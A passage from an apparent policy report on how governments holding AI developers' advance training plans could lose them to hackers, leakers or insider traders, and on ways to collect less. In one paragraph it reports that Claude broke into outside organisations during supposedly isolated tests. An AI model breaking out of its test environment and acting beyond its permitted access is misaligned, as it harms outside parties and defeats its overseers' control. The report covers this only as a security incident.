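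### Email at the State and Commerce departments

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes BIS. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest official account. The board, a panel of government and private experts, attributes the intrusion to Storm-0558, a group it links to the Chinese state. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

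Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's digital signing keys, and a flaw in Microsoft's software let it use the key to open almost any mailbox in the company's cloud email service. Better passwords at the Commerce Department would not have kept the group out. Encrypting attachments separately might have protected their contents, as long as officials did not keep the password in the same mailbox.

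The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid Microsoft for more detailed records of who had opened each mailbox and had written its own alert for unusual activity. Commerce had not bought those records. Microsoft told it on 23 June that hackers had taken data two days earlier, but later found that they had first got in on 6 June. Commerce then turned on the extra logging, but this could not recover the missing history, so the department could not fully assess what it had lost. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and recommended that cloud providers supply such logs at no extra charge.

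The hackers could not have found the answers to the BIS survey, because BIS did not send it until January 2024. But the board believes that they were looking for valuable, time-sensitive information, and they broke in just before Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing. The schedule of a large training run would fit that description. Fifteen months after the intrusion, BIS proposed that developers send their quarterly notifications by email.

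### The security plans of chemical plants

The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran an online tool for companies to report dangerous chemicals. A company had to tell CISA within 60 days of acquiring more than a set amount of one, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Top-Screen*. High-risk plants also had to submit an assessment of their weaknesses and a plan to address them, which could cover fences, locks, alarms and computer security. These assessments and plans resemble an AI developer's account of how it protects its model weights more closely than the other filings described here do. Unlike quarterly results, they could help an attacker for years.

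An intruder got into equipment connected to the tool between 23 and 26 January 2024. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* attributes the intrusion only to "a malicious actor". CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken data or gone beyond that equipment, but it warned all the companies in the programme that someone might have seen their filings. CISA had encrypted the filings and kept the keys where the intruder could not reach them. It took the tool offline and isolated it from the rest of the network.

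This is the most reassuring US case, because the encryption may have protected the companies even after an attacker got in. It also supports SIIA's suggestion that BIS replace email with a portal similar to another one that CISA runs. But Congress let the chemical programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, and CISA still had the filings online six months later. BIS may likewise still have developers' survey answers, nearly two years after Trump revoked the order behind the survey.

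Collecting less information also had a drawback for CISA. Companies had submitted workers' names and birth dates so that the government could check the workers for links to terrorism. CISA had not collected their addresses, so it could not warn them directly and had to ask their employers to do so.

### The Treasury and the foreign investment office

The Treasury breach, like the Commerce one, began with a supplier. The US Treasury Department (2024) told Congress in a letter that BeyondTrust, a software company, had informed it on 8 December that someone had stolen a key to a service used to give Treasury staff remote technical support. BeyondTrust had learned of the theft on 5 December and revoked the key at once, according to Dark Reading's *Chinese State Hackers Breach US Treasury Department*. In a letter, the Senate Banking Committee (2024) described the attacker as sponsored by the Chinese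 state and expressed concern about the tax and business information that Treasury holds.

Treasury took the service offline and said it had no evidence that the hackers still had access. The hackers had reached the Treasury Secretary's office and the office that administers economic sanctions, according to a Washington Post report cited by Fortune (2025). They also reached the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks, according to a CNN report described in SiliconANGLE's *Chinese hackers breached US government office that reviews foreign investments* (2025). The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which Treasury leads, carries out those reviews.

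Companies that want the committee's approval tell it about their owners, their technology and deals they may not have announced. These filings are exempt from FOIA, but the exemption would not have protected them from a foreign intelligence service with access to the office's computers. No public evidence shows that the hackers copied a company's filing, and the claim that they reached the office at all comes from the press.

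Eighteen months later, President Trump's executive order made Treasury and CISA two of the three agencies responsible for designing the testing process for frontier models. Developers have good reason to ask how both agencies and their suppliers would protect a training plan, although the past breaches don't prove that either agency's systems are still weak.

### Three attacks on the European Commission in 2026

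The European Commission was already receiving confidential information from AI developers when hackers attacked it in 2026. Developers of the most capable models have had to notify the Commission under Article 52 since August 2025. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about hacking incidents involving their models before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

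The first attack, on 30 January, hit a system for managing staff phones and may have exposed names and mobile numbers. The Commission contained the attack and cleaned the system within nine hours, according to ITPro's *European Commission confirms hackers breached mobile management platform*.

In March, hackers stole data from the cloud service that hosts the European Commission's public website. They claimed to have 350 gigabytes, and the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *European Commission confirms platform data breach* (2026). CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, later estimated that the hackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. This included the contents of emails, even though the Commission's internal systems were reportedly unaffected. CERT-EU thought the theft might affect at least 29 other EU bodies, according to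 the Russian-language article *Хакеры атаковали системы Еврокомиссии и могли получить доступ к персональным данным сотрудников* (2026).

The Commission detected a third attack on 22 October and confirmed it publicly on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. The attackers used a publicly available AI tool, and the Commission took several applications offline, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, which looks for weaknesses in computer systems. The affected services included staff pay and medical claims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026).

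The Commission's spokesperson said on 19 November that there was no evidence of a breach affecting staff as a whole. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană confirmă că atacul cibernetic a compromis date personale* reports that he confirmed four days later that the attack had exposed the personal data of people who used EU Academy, a training website open to outsiders. The Commission was still investigating how much the attackers had taken and had not named them.

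There is no public sign that any of these attackers reached the AI Office's files. The evidence that they did not is fairly good for the January attack, which hit one system for a few hours, but much weaker for the October attack, because the Commission had not finished its investigation and had already had to add to its first account. Since Article 78 of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity, developers could reasonably ask the Commission whether the AI Office shares passwords, email or storage with the systems the attackers reached.

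### Breaches of US agencies in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that intruders had accessed staff emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances. The breach closely resembles the risk to AI developers because the banks had little choice about what their supervisor knew, and its staff discussed that information by email.

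Information that companies share voluntarily can be exposed too. In *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports a breach of a Homeland Security network that the government and private companies use to exchange sensitive but unclassified information.

In August 2026, the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Chinese hacking operation. According to an affidavit described in CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*, the hackers broke into three Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in September 2024. Their attempts on NASA and the Senate failed. The Chinese embassy said it was not familiar with the details and that China opposes all cyberattacks.

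The affidavit does not name the laboratories. That matters to AI developers because ten Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health were among the first members of the TRAINS Taskforce, which gives CAISI feedback on its tests. The government created the taskforce two months after the break-ins, so the hackers could have found its work only if they had kept their access.

Several more agencies reported intrusions in November 2026. Hackers got into some systems at FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. Others reached an FBI database of warrants and background checks and a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used to analyse public information. Officials were confident that the intruders in the latter system had not seen classified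 material. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that US officials believe the intruders at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture used ARTEX, the tool that Politico named in the Commission attack.

As of early December 2026, no breach of the Commerce Department, including NIST and CAISI, had been widely reported for 2025 or 2026. No public account of the other US breaches mentions an AI developer's plans. If AI tools keep making it easier to search for weaknesses, attackers will be able to try more agencies, including small ones they might once have ignored. California's emergency office and New York's new AI office may have been relatively safe because few foreign hackers had heard of them, but that protection is likely to weaken.

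### Estimating the risk to AI reports

Hackers clearly want the information companies give governments, and they sometimes get it. But these cases cannot be used to estimate the annual probability that someone will steal an AI report, because they come from a much larger, unknown number of government systems, most of which never make the news. The cases also differ in what the intruders wanted, how well the agency had protected the information, and whether anyone took it.

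The absence of a known leak is also weak evidence that the information is secure. BIS, CAISI, the European Commission, California and the National Cyber Director's office have held developers' information for about seven years combined, assuming that BIS kept its survey answers. If each had a 10% chance per year of losing that information to hackers, there would still be a 48% chance that none of them had lost it by now (0.9^7). Even at an annual risk of 35%, there would be a 5% chance. The calculation assumes that the holders are equally exposed and that someone would have noticed and announced any theft.

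That last assumption is doubtful, because the public often hears about an intrusion weeks or months after the agency does.

| Intrusion | When the agency knew | When the public knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC's EDGAR system | October 2016 | 20 September 2017 | About 11 months |
| Commerce Department email | 23 June 2023 | 11 July 2023 | 18 days |
| CISA's chemical security tool | 26 January 2024 | March 2024, through the press | Five to nine weeks |
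| Treasury | 8 December 2024 | 30 December 2024 | 22 days |
| European Commission, third attack | 22 October 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 28 days |

CISA officially disclosed the intrusion only after the press had reported it, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* (2024). It held its first online briefing for companies on 24 June, 150 days after it found the intrusion. If an AI developer had to wait that long to be told, a rival or a spy could use a stolen start date before the developer knew to change its plans.

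Some thefts may never become public. SEC investigators could compare the trades in the EDGAR case with the stolen filings, but an intelligence service that used a stolen training plan to decide whom to recruit would leave no trading records to check. The lack of public cases is therefore stronger evidence against widespread trading on stolen AI reports than against espionage.

### The developers' own security

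A developer has the same plans on its own systems, usually in more detail and in more places. Its staff discuss them in meetings and messages long before anyone writes an advance report. A thief who could easily steal the plans from the developer would have little need to attack a government.

Developers' security has also failed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into outside organisations during tests that should have been cut off from the internet. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the earliest cases dated from April, but the company did not find them until it audited its tests in July. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said many cybersecurity experts would see this as "sloppy". The failures suggest that a leading developer could miss a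 serious problem on its own systems for about three months, though they did not expose Anthropic's plans.

Microsoft, whose models CAISI tests, also supplies email to many agencies. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that hackers working for a different government had accessed sensitive company email and source code. The State Department noticed the 2023 intrusion before Microsoft did, so a company does not always protect information better than the government.

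Counting publicly known breaches would make governments look less secure relative to companies than they are. Federal agencies must report major incidents to Congress, but a private company can often keep the theft of its internal plans secret. Publicly traded companies must disclose cyberattacks that would matter to investors, a requirement that has applied to Anthropic only since November.

If thefts from the developer and the agency are independent, the chance that someone steals a plan from at least one of them is:

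1 − (1 − c) × (1 − g)

Here c is the chance of theft from the company and g is the chance of theft from the government. For example, if c is 10% and g is 5%, giving the plan to the government raises the total risk from 10% to 14.5%. If the company improves its security enough to cut c to 1%, the total is about 6%, and nearly all of it comes from the government's copy. The government's copy would add less risk if both copies depended on the same email provider, because a single failure at the provider could expose both.

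The formula covers one developer's plan, but an agency may hold several. If five developers each had a 10% chance of losing their plans in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of all five losing them that year would be one in 100,000. If an agency kept the five plans in one folder, and the folder had a 5% chance of being stolen that year, the chance of losing all five would be one in 20. An intelligence service that wanted to compare the whole industry's plans might therefore target the agency even if each company were easier to break into.

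## Leaks and misuse by people with authorised access

Even an agency that kept every hacker out would have to let some people read developers' plans, including testers, lawyers, political appointees and contractors. There is no public record of anyone with this access leaking or misusing an advance report. But insiders have exposed other secrets held by the US government, and officials have taken action against one developer.

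### A contractor who took the job in order to leak

Charles Littlejohn became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 2017 to steal President Trump's tax returns. According to a court ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Upholds 5-Year Sentence for Leaker* (2026), he wanted people to see the returns before deciding how to vote, and in 2019 he gave them to a New York Times reporter. In 2020 he stole the tax records of about 7,600 of the wealthiest Americans and 600 entities and gave them to the news organisation ProPublica. He said taxpayers deserved to know how easily the rich avoided tax.

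Littlejohn got around IRS controls meant to detect large downloads, according to the Justice Department's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations*. He ran broad searches that hid his real target, uploaded the results to a private website and saved them on his own devices, including an iPod. Such controls would be even less useful for training plans, because a plan might be only a few pages long and an official who copied one would seem to be doing normal work.

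Prosecutors charged Littlejohn in September 2023, more than two years after ProPublica began publishing the leaked records in June 2021. If tracing a leaked training plan took as long, the developer would have released the model, and probably replaced it, before learning who was responsible. The IRS at first notified about 70,000 taxpayers, according to The Washington Times (2025). By November 2024 it had counted about 406,000 victims, mostly businesses, and about 12,200 of its letters had come back undelivered, according to *Thousands of Notifications to Taxpayers Affected by the Large-Scale Data Breach* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA).

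Littlejohn pleaded guilty to one count of disclosing tax information. The judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum, although the range under the sentencing guidelines was one to one and a half years. The judge also imposed a $5,000 fine and 300 hours of community service, according to TaxProf Blog's *Former Contractor Who Leaked Trump's Tax Returns Sentenced to 5 Years* (2024). An appeals court upheld the prison term in July 2026. The Treasury canceled all 31 of its contracts with his employer, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which had total obligations of $21 million, according to the department's *Treasury Cancels Contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton* (2026).

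Section 705(d), which carries a maximum of one year in prison, protects AI developers less well than tax law protects taxpayers. Taxpayers can also sue the government if an employee wrongly discloses their returns or looks at them without authority. They can claim $1,000 for each violation, or more if they prove greater damage. ProPublica's *The Trump DOJ Quietly Intervened to Ink a Huge Payout* reports that the government paid $2.5 million to five people and companies, some connected to Trump's businesses, who had sued over the leak. ProPublica has an interest in the case because it received the stolen data. Developers have no similar right to sue if officials look through their training plans out of curiosity.

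Heavier penalties might not have stopped Littlejohn, who carried out his scheme over two to three years and knew it was illegal. An official who believed a planned training run endangered the public might be just as hard to deter.

### A regulator's study of the power grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the transmission of electricity between US states. In early 2013 its chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, told staff to identify the substations whose loss would most damage the grid. A senior official wrote that the analysis would be "a very nice road map" for someone planning an attack.

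Wellinghoff wanted power companies to improve their security, so he shared the findings with them. Nobody had first checked whether the material was classified, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015). A colleague suggested using generic examples, but Wellinghoff refused. FERC collected 106 signed confidentiality agreements, yet some federal officials and congressional staff saw the material without signing one. Someone also took parts of the analysis out of the building without permission, on a laptop and a portable device.

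In March 2014 the Wall Street Journal published the study's main finding. An attack on as few as nine of the country's 45,000 transmission substations could cause a nationwide blackout, according to Physics Today's *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (2014). The newspaper did not name the most critical substations, according to a FERC statement reposted in StopPATH WV's *FERC Says Wall Street Journal Is Irresponsible*. In written answers published by the Senate Energy Committee, FERC said no current employee had supplied the study. Wellinghoff, who had left FERC in 2013, denied releasing specific information but acknowledged discussing the general weaknesses with at least one journalist.

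The inspector general at first said that officials should have classified the study. The Energy Department later decided that it was unclassified, partly because the study assumed that every safety system would fail at a time of peak demand. That left almost no way to punish a leak. FERC told the inspector general that it could not penalise people who had left the government, or had never worked there, for disclosing sensitive but unclassified information.

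The same problem arose in March 2015, when Wellinghoff showed a conference part of a deposition that FERC had filmed during a market manipulation investigation. He maintained that the video was public. The DOE Office of Inspector General disagreed in its *Review of Allegations of Improper Disclosure* (2015), and found that FERC's guidance for departing staff relied on rules, including the Trade Secrets Act, that applied almost entirely to current employees. A former CAISI official who revealed a developer's plan might therefore also escape that Act. Laws against stealing government records or trade secrets could still apply, but it would be harder to prove that the official had used a remembered date than that they had copied a file.

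Congress later required sanctions for people who knowingly and wilfully disclose sensitive grid information, and FERC (2016) adopted them. The text on GovInfo lists commissioners, officers, employees and agents, so it is unclear whether the sanctions apply to someone who has left. No comparable rule covers AI developers' plans.

### When disclosure is whistleblowing

Whistleblowers report suspected wrongdoing, usually to someone who can investigate it. US law protects federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be law-breaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If a statute specifically forbids releasing the information, they may lose this protection by going to the press, but they can still take it to an inspector general. An official who found that a developer had hidden a dangerous test result could report it to an inspector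 general without making the developer's training start date public.

Littlejohn also had a lawful channel, because tax law lets people with authorised access give returns to Congress's tax committees if they believe the returns may show misconduct or abuse. But his main complaint about the wealthy seems to have been that the tax system was too easy on them, and he gave thousands of people's private records to journalists.

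If an agency treated every disclosure as a leak, worried staff would have less reason to go to the inspector general instead of a reporter. A bill introduced in November 2026 would encourage reporting of one kind of misuse by rewarding people who tell federal law enforcement about suspected insider trading on prediction markets (Bulusu, 2026, *US lawmakers introduce bill to crack down on insider trading*). A CAISI employee who noticed a colleague's bets could report them without revealing any developer's plans.

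### Betting and trading by officials

An official who knows a release date can profit from it without telling anyone. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that the ban on insider trading in shares applies to members of Congress, executive-branch officials, judges and their staff. Senior officials must also disclose most share trades above $1,000 within 45 days. These rules would cover an official who bought Anthropic's shares after reading its training plan, but a contract that pays out depending on a model's release date is not a share.

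The Commodity Exchange Act also bars federal employees from using unpublished information from their jobs to trade commodities or swaps (contracts whose payoff depends on a price or an event), according to the text on Justia. The STOCK Act extended this ban to Congress and the courts, according to notes on CustomsMobile. Another clause, quoted in A&O Shearman's *DOJ and CFTC Charge US Soldier for Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*, forbids anyone to misappropriate information "held or created" by a federal agency for such trades. The word "held" matters to AI developers because they create their own training plans and the agency only holds them. Lawyers call this the Eddie Murphy rule, after a film in which his character trades on an unpublished government report about orange juice, as Foley explains.

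The ban covers prediction markets only if their contracts count as swaps. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the Act, says they do, while several states call them gambling, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Says Prediction Markets Are Derivatives, Not Gambling*. The case against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on the raid in Venezuela, is the first to use the rule. He allegedly spent about $34,000 and made more than $400,000, according to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026). If courts reject the CFTC's view, prosecutors could still bring other charges, such as wire fraud. They have also accused the Google engineer of that crime, according to BCLP's *Should Your Company Policy Cover Prediction Markets?* (2026).

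Ethics regulations separately forbid current executive-branch employees to use non-public information for their own benefit or anyone else's. The White House reminded its staff of this by email in March 2026 (Deseret News, 2026). The Senate went further in April and barred its members, officers and staff from prediction markets altogether. Frankel, Smith and Gross (2026) call this step "substantively modest" in *Big Issues Linger After Senate Prediction Market Trading Ban*. A House committee has added a ban for military and Defense Department staff to a defence bill, according to Brower (2026). Neither ban covers the Commerce Department, where CAISI's testers work.

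A bill by Representative Ritchie Torres would cover the whole executive branch, but only for prediction-market contracts tied to government policy or political outcomes, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Bill Bans Officials' Insider Trading On Prediction Markets*.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Does it forbid a bet on a model's release date? |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Exchange Act | Federal employees, Congress, the courts, and anyone who misappropriates an agency's information | Yes, if the person uses inside information and the contract is a swap |
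| Executive-branch ethics regulations | Current employees | Yes, if the person uses inside information |
| Senate ban of April 2026 | Senators, officers and staff | Yes, whatever the person knows |
| Torres bill (proposed) | Elected officials, political appointees, and executive-branch and congressional staff | Probably not, unless the release depends on a government decision |

The watchdog group CREW proposes a broader ban in *Executive branch employees must be banned from prediction markets*. It would bar all political appointees from these markets, along with career officials who file public financial reports. Other career staff would be barred only from betting on political or military events. A junior tester at CAISI could still bet on AI releases, and investigators would have to prove the tester had used inside information. They might not try if the sums were small, because a CFTC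 official has said the agency will not pursue "trivial" cases.

### Conflicts of interest and job moves

Officials could also use a developer's plans to help its competitor. The main conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take part in a specific government matter that affects their own finances, their spouse's, or those of a company they are discussing a job with. A government tester discussing a job with xAI could not evaluate xAI's next model. But the law restricts taking part in government decisions, so it would not necessarily stop the tester from reading and remembering Google's plans.

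This law also does not apply to the president or vice president, so a president could favour a developer his family had invested in without breaking it.

Officials may leave government to join an AI developer. A related law, section 207, mainly limits how they can then lobby the government. They may not represent the company to the government on specific matters they worked on, and senior officials generally may not lobby their old agency for a year. The law does not stop a former tester who has seen competitors' release schedules from privately advising a new employer on when to release a model. Confidentiality rules are then the main safeguard, and FERC's experience suggests that they are weak once someone has left.

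### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, the administration chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to run CAISI. According to Tom's Hardware, Burns moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to take the post, then lost it after four days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that this happened after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic.

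The Commerce Department did not give that reason. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that an official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Hindustan Times reported that some officials felt the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. No one in these accounts accuses Burns of leaking or misusing anything, so the dispute was about whom the government should trust with access.

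Caution was reasonable because CAISI's director can learn about unreleased models from five competing developers, and giving up equity does not end friendships or rule out returning to a former employer. Ethics rules already address part of this risk by normally barring new officials from specific matters involving a company they worked for in the past year. Burns could have left Anthropic's tests to a deputy, but that would not have reassured OpenAI or Google, because a former Anthropic employee would still have seen their secrets.

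Rejecting everyone with such ties would also leave few candidates who have worked on frontier models. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's science office and then worked at the research nonprofit MITRE. Fall resigned in July, and the director of NIST became acting head, according to The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026). Developers had dealt with three heads of CAISI in about three months, which probably made it harder to know who had seen their information.

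Ties to Anthropic had also drawn criticism under President Biden. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes White House technology staff with links to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. The complaint was about their influence on policy, not their access to developers' plans.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

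Officials can also use what they know for a government purpose the developer did not expect. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

According to the White House's explanation in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had made its Mythos model available to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Another source blamed Anthropic's poor communication with the administration. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same name, points out that the Axios article relies heavily on unnamed sources.

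Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI at the time, so the government already had information that the company had volunteered. No known source shows that officials used any of it to decide on the controls. The White House said it was concerned about who had access to a model. Officials could have learned who had access from an intelligence agency, another company or Anthropic itself. The messages about trusted partners that the government listed in the Protect Democracy lawsuit begin on 25 June, too late to have prompted the action.

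The case still gives developers a reason to be careful. CAISI and BIS, which administers export controls, are both part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. A company that reports to the department is therefore reporting to an organisation that can make it withdraw a product.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received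 similar demands.

The FTC demanded this material directly from the companies, under its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. No known source shows that it used anything they had volunteered to CAISI. Investigators could have based many of their questions on Anthropic's public accounts of its safety incidents. Using public accounts this way may discourage companies from publishing them, but that is a different problem from an agency passing on a confidential report.

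### Why developers might report less

A developer can become cautious about reporting without proof that officials misuse reports. Suppose that a model earns $40 million a day. Nineteen days offline, as in Anthropic's case, would cost $760 million. If reporting a worrying forecast raised the chance of an order taking the model offline for that long by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $7.6 million. A developer that considered only its own profits would volunteer the forecast only if it expected the government's help to be worth more than that. But if officials would have found out anyway, silence would gain the developer little and could make them angrier.

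A developer worried about misuse would probably cut its forecasts first. Officials can check a start date once training begins, but a company that predicts too little can later say the model surprised it. The report could therefore lose its most useful part and still contain the dates and compute figures that help rivals and spies.

There is some evidence that companies think this way. After Wellinghoff showed the video, a law firm warned FERC that such disclosures could have a "chilling effect" on people's willingness to give it information. The inspector general quoted the warning, although the firm had an obvious interest. Hindustan Times cites analysts who thought developers might change their release plans if they feared security officials would slow them down. OpenAI has urged the government to strengthen CAISI, a civilian body.

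No developer is publicly known to have left a testing agreement because of the export controls, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government within two weeks of the controls taking effect. These facts are weak evidence of trust, because refusing might have been risky and outsiders cannot see whether companies' reports have become shorter or vaguer.

Despite these worries, a regulator must be able to act on what it learns. If a developer reported that its next model would probably help amateurs make biological weapons, officials who had promised never to use the report could do nothing about it. Such a promise would also let a company protect itself from enforcement by reporting every problem first. Developers can reasonably ask officials not to use a safety report in an unrelated dispute, such as one over a military contract, but not to ignore the danger it describes.

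The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 bars agencies from using the cyber threat information that companies share to take enforcement action against those companies' lawful activities. Few training plans would qualify as cyber threat information, and a similar rule for them would be hard to enforce. An official who had read a plan would know what to ask for in a subpoena, and could then cite the company's answer as the source. In criminal cases, prosecutors who compel a witness to testify under immunity must later prove that any evidence against the witness came from an independent source. If an agency accepted the same burden in unrelated cases, it would have to record how it learned each fact, and a developer could check that record.

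## Ways to collect less and protect it better

Collecting less data (data minimisation) protects against hackers, careless staff and political appointees alike, because none of them can leak or misuse a start date that the agency never received. Limits on how officials use a report also matter less if it contains little worth misusing. But officials then have less information to prepare with, so an agency has to know why it needs each field.

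### A less detailed report

Suppose a developer plans to start the same training run of 5 × 10^27 operations on 1 September 2027, and to give the trained model to a government testing body for six weeks from 1 March 2028. The table compares a detailed report of these plans with a coarser one.

| Field | Detailed report | Coarser report |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 September 2027 | July to September 2027 |
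| End of training | 24 January 2028 | Left out |
| Training compute | 5 × 10^27 operations | Between 10^27 and 10^28 |
| Cluster | Address and peak speed | Left out |
| Government testing | Six weeks from 1 March 2028 | Six weeks, starting between January and March 2028 |
| Time from end of training to release | 90 to 120 days | Left out |

A reader of the detailed report could expect the release 53 to 83 days after testing starts, which gives a 30-day window from 23 April to 23 May 2028. A reader who had only the coarser report but guessed the same gap would get a 120-day window, from 23 February to 22 June.

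Nearly all of that information comes from the testing row. The start quarter and the compute band reveal very little by themselves. Even a reader who knew the cluster's speed from other sources could only estimate that the run would last between 23 and 386 days, using the earlier range for utilisation. The testing row is therefore the most revealing field and also the one the testing body needs most, so an agency can make it less precise but can't leave it out.

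The testing body could still plan its staffing. If one team can complete two six-week tests in a quarter, and three developers report tests for the first quarter of 2028, the body knows months ahead that it needs a second team. Each developer could then confirm the exact day of its test 30 days in advance. In the example, the developer would do this on 31 January, a week after training ended, when it would be too late to poison the training data or sabotage the run. But if all three developers wanted the same six weeks, the body would find out only a month ahead.

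Coarser dates protect best against traders. From the detailed report, a trader could tell that a bet on the model being released before 23 April will almost certainly lose. With the coarser report, the odds would look roughly even. Rivals and spies need less precision, so an agency that uses coarser dates still has to protect the report.

Reporting compute in bands weakens a check on companies' forecasts. Belfield wanted officials to compare a company's forecast with its planned compute, but with a tenfold band, a company could predict far too little and still be consistent with the bottom of the band. Officials could accept bands by default and ask for the exact figure only when a forecast looks odd.

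The timing of a report can undo the blurring. If a company had to report as soon as a run was 90 days away, the date on the report would reveal the start date, however vaguely the company described it. Fixed reporting days and calendar quarters avoid this. Rules that require a report only when a company nears a threshold keep smaller runs out of government files, but a company's first report then reveals that it is nearing the threshold. Officials also cannot tell whether a company that files nothing has no plans or has broken the rule. If every covered company filed a form on the same day, including those with nothing to report, a thief who could only count messages could not tell which companies had plans to report.

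Yes-or-no answers can sometimes replace numbers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that companies tell the public whether a model crosses a capability threshold without giving its exact scores. Companies could report forecasts the same way in advance reports, perhaps with a third answer for models they expect to come close to the threshold. But a yes-or-no answer is hard to check, so the paper also recommends giving government agencies confidential details and access to the models.

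Charnock and colleagues recognise that early knowledge of a new training run is commercially sensitive, and they suggest replacing detailed compute figures with high-level or normalised summaries. A company could say, for example, that its next run will use four times as much compute as its last. This would show officials the pace of development without the amount of compute, although anyone who knew the previous figure could calculate the new one. Charnock and colleagues also name the four disclosures about internal models they would prioritise: the dangerous behaviour a company monitors and how it plans to respond, its safeguards, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, and how much human experts review changes to its training systems. None of these is a date or a compute figure, so a regulator concerned mainly with internal use could learn a lot without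 holding anyone's schedule.

Vague rules make it harder to limit what governments collect. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) thought that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions are likely to make companies report too much to avoid liability for omissions, which would overwhelm the officials who read the reports. A short form with fixed fields would help both companies and officials.

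### Where a training date belongs

An agency can protect some of the information it collects more strictly than the rest. In 2024, MIRI recommended that BIS use three tiers of confidentiality. The highest would cover "algorithmic secrets", such as a discovery that lets AI systems learn much faster, and probably the locations of model weights and details of a company's cybersecurity. The middle tier would cover information that particular agencies or trusted partners could see but the public could not, such as results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The lowest would cover general information that would do little harm if it leaked.

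MIRI did not place training dates in any tier. Before a run, a date on its own seems to belong in the middle tier, because testers need it and the public usually does not. If it were in the highest tier, anyone scheduling a test would need the same clearance as someone reading about secret training methods.

A file that contains the date together with the cluster's address and a description of its defences belongs in the highest tier. An agency should therefore set the tier for the whole file, or keep the fields in separate systems and let very few people open more than one. Separation gives limited protection, because an outsider may already know the address from satellite images.

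The right tier also changes with time, so each field needs a review date as well as a label. A start date could drop to the lowest tier once the model is on sale, but a description of the cluster's defences should stay in the highest tier as long as the company uses them.

### Sending and storing the report

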